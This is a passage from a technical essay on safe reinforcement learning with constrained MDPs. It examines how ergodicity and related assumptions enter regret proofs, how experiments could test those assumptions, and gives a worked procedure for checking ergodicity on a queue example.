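Demanding realistic assumptions from the start might also have prevented some of the progress on relaxing ergodicity. The first analysis of average-reward CMDPs with general policy classes assumed ergodic environments. *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization* (Satheesh and Aggarwal, 2026) relaxes this to the unichain condition. Its algorithm is again primal-dual, with an explicit burn-in period to handle states that the agent leaves for good. If reviewers had rejected the ergodic result as unrealistic, the later work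 would have had less to build on.

This is a good argument for publishing theorems with strong assumptions, but it doesn't justify leaving those assumptions unexplained. Adding a paragraph on where ergodicity fails doesn't weaken the theorem. Authors can't foresee every application, but they can name the step of the proof that needs the assumption and describe the kinds of environments that violate it. Users can then compare these environments with their own systems.

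Authors may also fear that reviewers will hold such a paragraph against them. NeurIPS promises in the checklist to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

### Whether experiments test the assumption

Experiments on safe learning usually measure how often an agent violates its constraints. To test an assumption, they would also need to vary whether it holds while keeping everything else the same, or at least measure whether it held.

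Two experiments discussed earlier are outcome tests. Oh and colleagues (2025) tested an imperfect filter, although their theorem assumes a perfect one. They saw no violations in five runs per task, but this is weak evidence about rare failures. Even if 45% of runs contained a violation, five runs in a row would have none about 5% of the time. The experiments of Zuo and colleagues (2026) support their use of regularisation but hardly test their theory of the margin.

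Ma and colleagues come closer to testing an assumption. In a grid world with an uncertain model, their robust algorithm performed safely, while a non-robust method could violate the worst-case constraints. This comparison tests the common assumption that the agent will operate in the environment it trained for. It does not test strong duality, which their algorithm is designed not to need, because a method that does not account for model uncertainty can violate a worst-case constraint whether or not there is a duality gap.

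Other studies trace a violation to a particular step of the algorithm. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that primal-dual methods that reuse data from earlier policies significantly underestimate costs and therefore fail to satisfy the constraint. For example, if the limit is 25, the true cost is 30 and the estimate is 22, the algorithm lowers λ when it should raise it. Convergence proofs that assume accurate cost estimates don't cover this situation, but practitioners can check for it by comparing estimated costs with true costs.

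A low violation rate can weaken the estimates that safety depends on. Some methods learn a feasibility function, which estimates the states from which the agent can remain safe. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove that the bound on this function's estimation error grows as the proportion of violating samples shrinks. Among 10,000 samples, a violation rate of 10% provides 1,000 examples of failure, and a simple count of them has a typical relative error of about 3%. A rate of 0.1% provides only ten examples, which raises that error to about 32%. An agent that has just become safe may therefore become less safe, and an evaluation at the wrong moment would miss this.

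The remedy is to train an additional policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the original one, and to learn from both. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. On a physical robot, the violations would cause the damage the constraint is meant to prevent, so anyone using the method outside a simulator needs to know that it relies on violations being harmless during training.

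A researcher could use the queue from the section on stable long-run patterns to test whether an algorithm needs the ergodicity assumption. The same algorithm would run on two versions of the queue, one as described and one in which the controller can also switch off arrivals and service. If long-run violations rose only in the second version, the assumption would matter for that algorithm. If they stayed the same, the assumption in the proof would probably be stronger than the algorithm needs.

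### "The CMDP is ergodic", written out in full

An author could replace the bare assumption with the following passage, written for a theorem like the one Aggarwal and colleagues prove for their model-free algorithm.

- *Meaning.* Under every policy the learner might use, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the chain is not locked in a cycle. With finitely many states and actions, the mixing time and the hitting time then have finite upper limits that cover all policies.
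- *Place in the proof.* The finite mixing time makes the measured constraint values nearly unbiased once the algorithm has discarded the early steps. The finite hitting time ensures that each epoch contains enough visits to every state. Strong duality does not depend on ergodicity, since Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove it under the weaker condition that their title names.
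- *Plausible domain.* The assumption suits queues in which arrivals and service are always possible. It can also suit tasks with resets, as *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* proves for episodic learning, because a reset links the end of each episode to the start of the next.
- *Known violations.* Satheesh and Aggarwal point out that the assumption fails when there are transient states, which the agent eventually leaves for good. The loading bay behind a one-way door is one. The assumption also fails if the controller can switch the process off, or if the agent can break something that nobody will repair.
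- *Effect of failure.* With a transient state, the long-run average may still be the same from every start, but the hitting time is infinite and the formula for the epoch length gives no usable value. With two recurrent sets, the average can depend on the start. If the agent gets stuck where it earns no constraint reward, λ rises forever. For a requirement of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, it rises by 50 every 10,000 epochs, with no effect on the shortfall.
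- *How to check it.* If the possible transitions are known, use the elimination procedure below. Otherwise, look for ways in which the agent could get stuck, and do not rely on trial runs alone.

The procedure checks one target state at a time. It starts with the set of all other states and removes any state in which every action has some chance of leading out of the set, repeating until none qualify. If any states are left, some policy can keep the agent among them forever, away from the target, so the environment is not ergodic. If the set ends up empty for every target, the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. Finding one state in which every action has some chance of leaving the agent where it is is then enough to rule out cycles as well.

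In the queue example, let the first target be a full queue of five customers. From four customers, every action has some chance of leading to five, so four drops out of the set. Three then drops out because it can lead to four, and so on down to an empty queue. All the other states also drop out for every other target, and the queue can always stay the same length for a step, so it is ergodic. If the controller can switch off arrivals, a queue of four can stay at four or shrink, so nothing drops out and the check fails at the first target.

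The procedure requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. When the designer doesn't know even that, data can help detect slow mixing. In the earlier chain that switches between two states with probability 0.01, the average shares measured from the two starts differ by more than 0.4 in runs of 100 steps, but by only 0.005 in runs of 10,000. If the shares still differ in long runs from different starts, the chain either mixes very slowly or has more than one recurrent set.

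Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because the runs cover only the policies the designer tried and can miss rare events. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of jamming the robot's lift permanently, a test of 10,000 steps can easily miss the fault. The maintenance records of similar lifts are a better place to look for it than a trial with a new robot.
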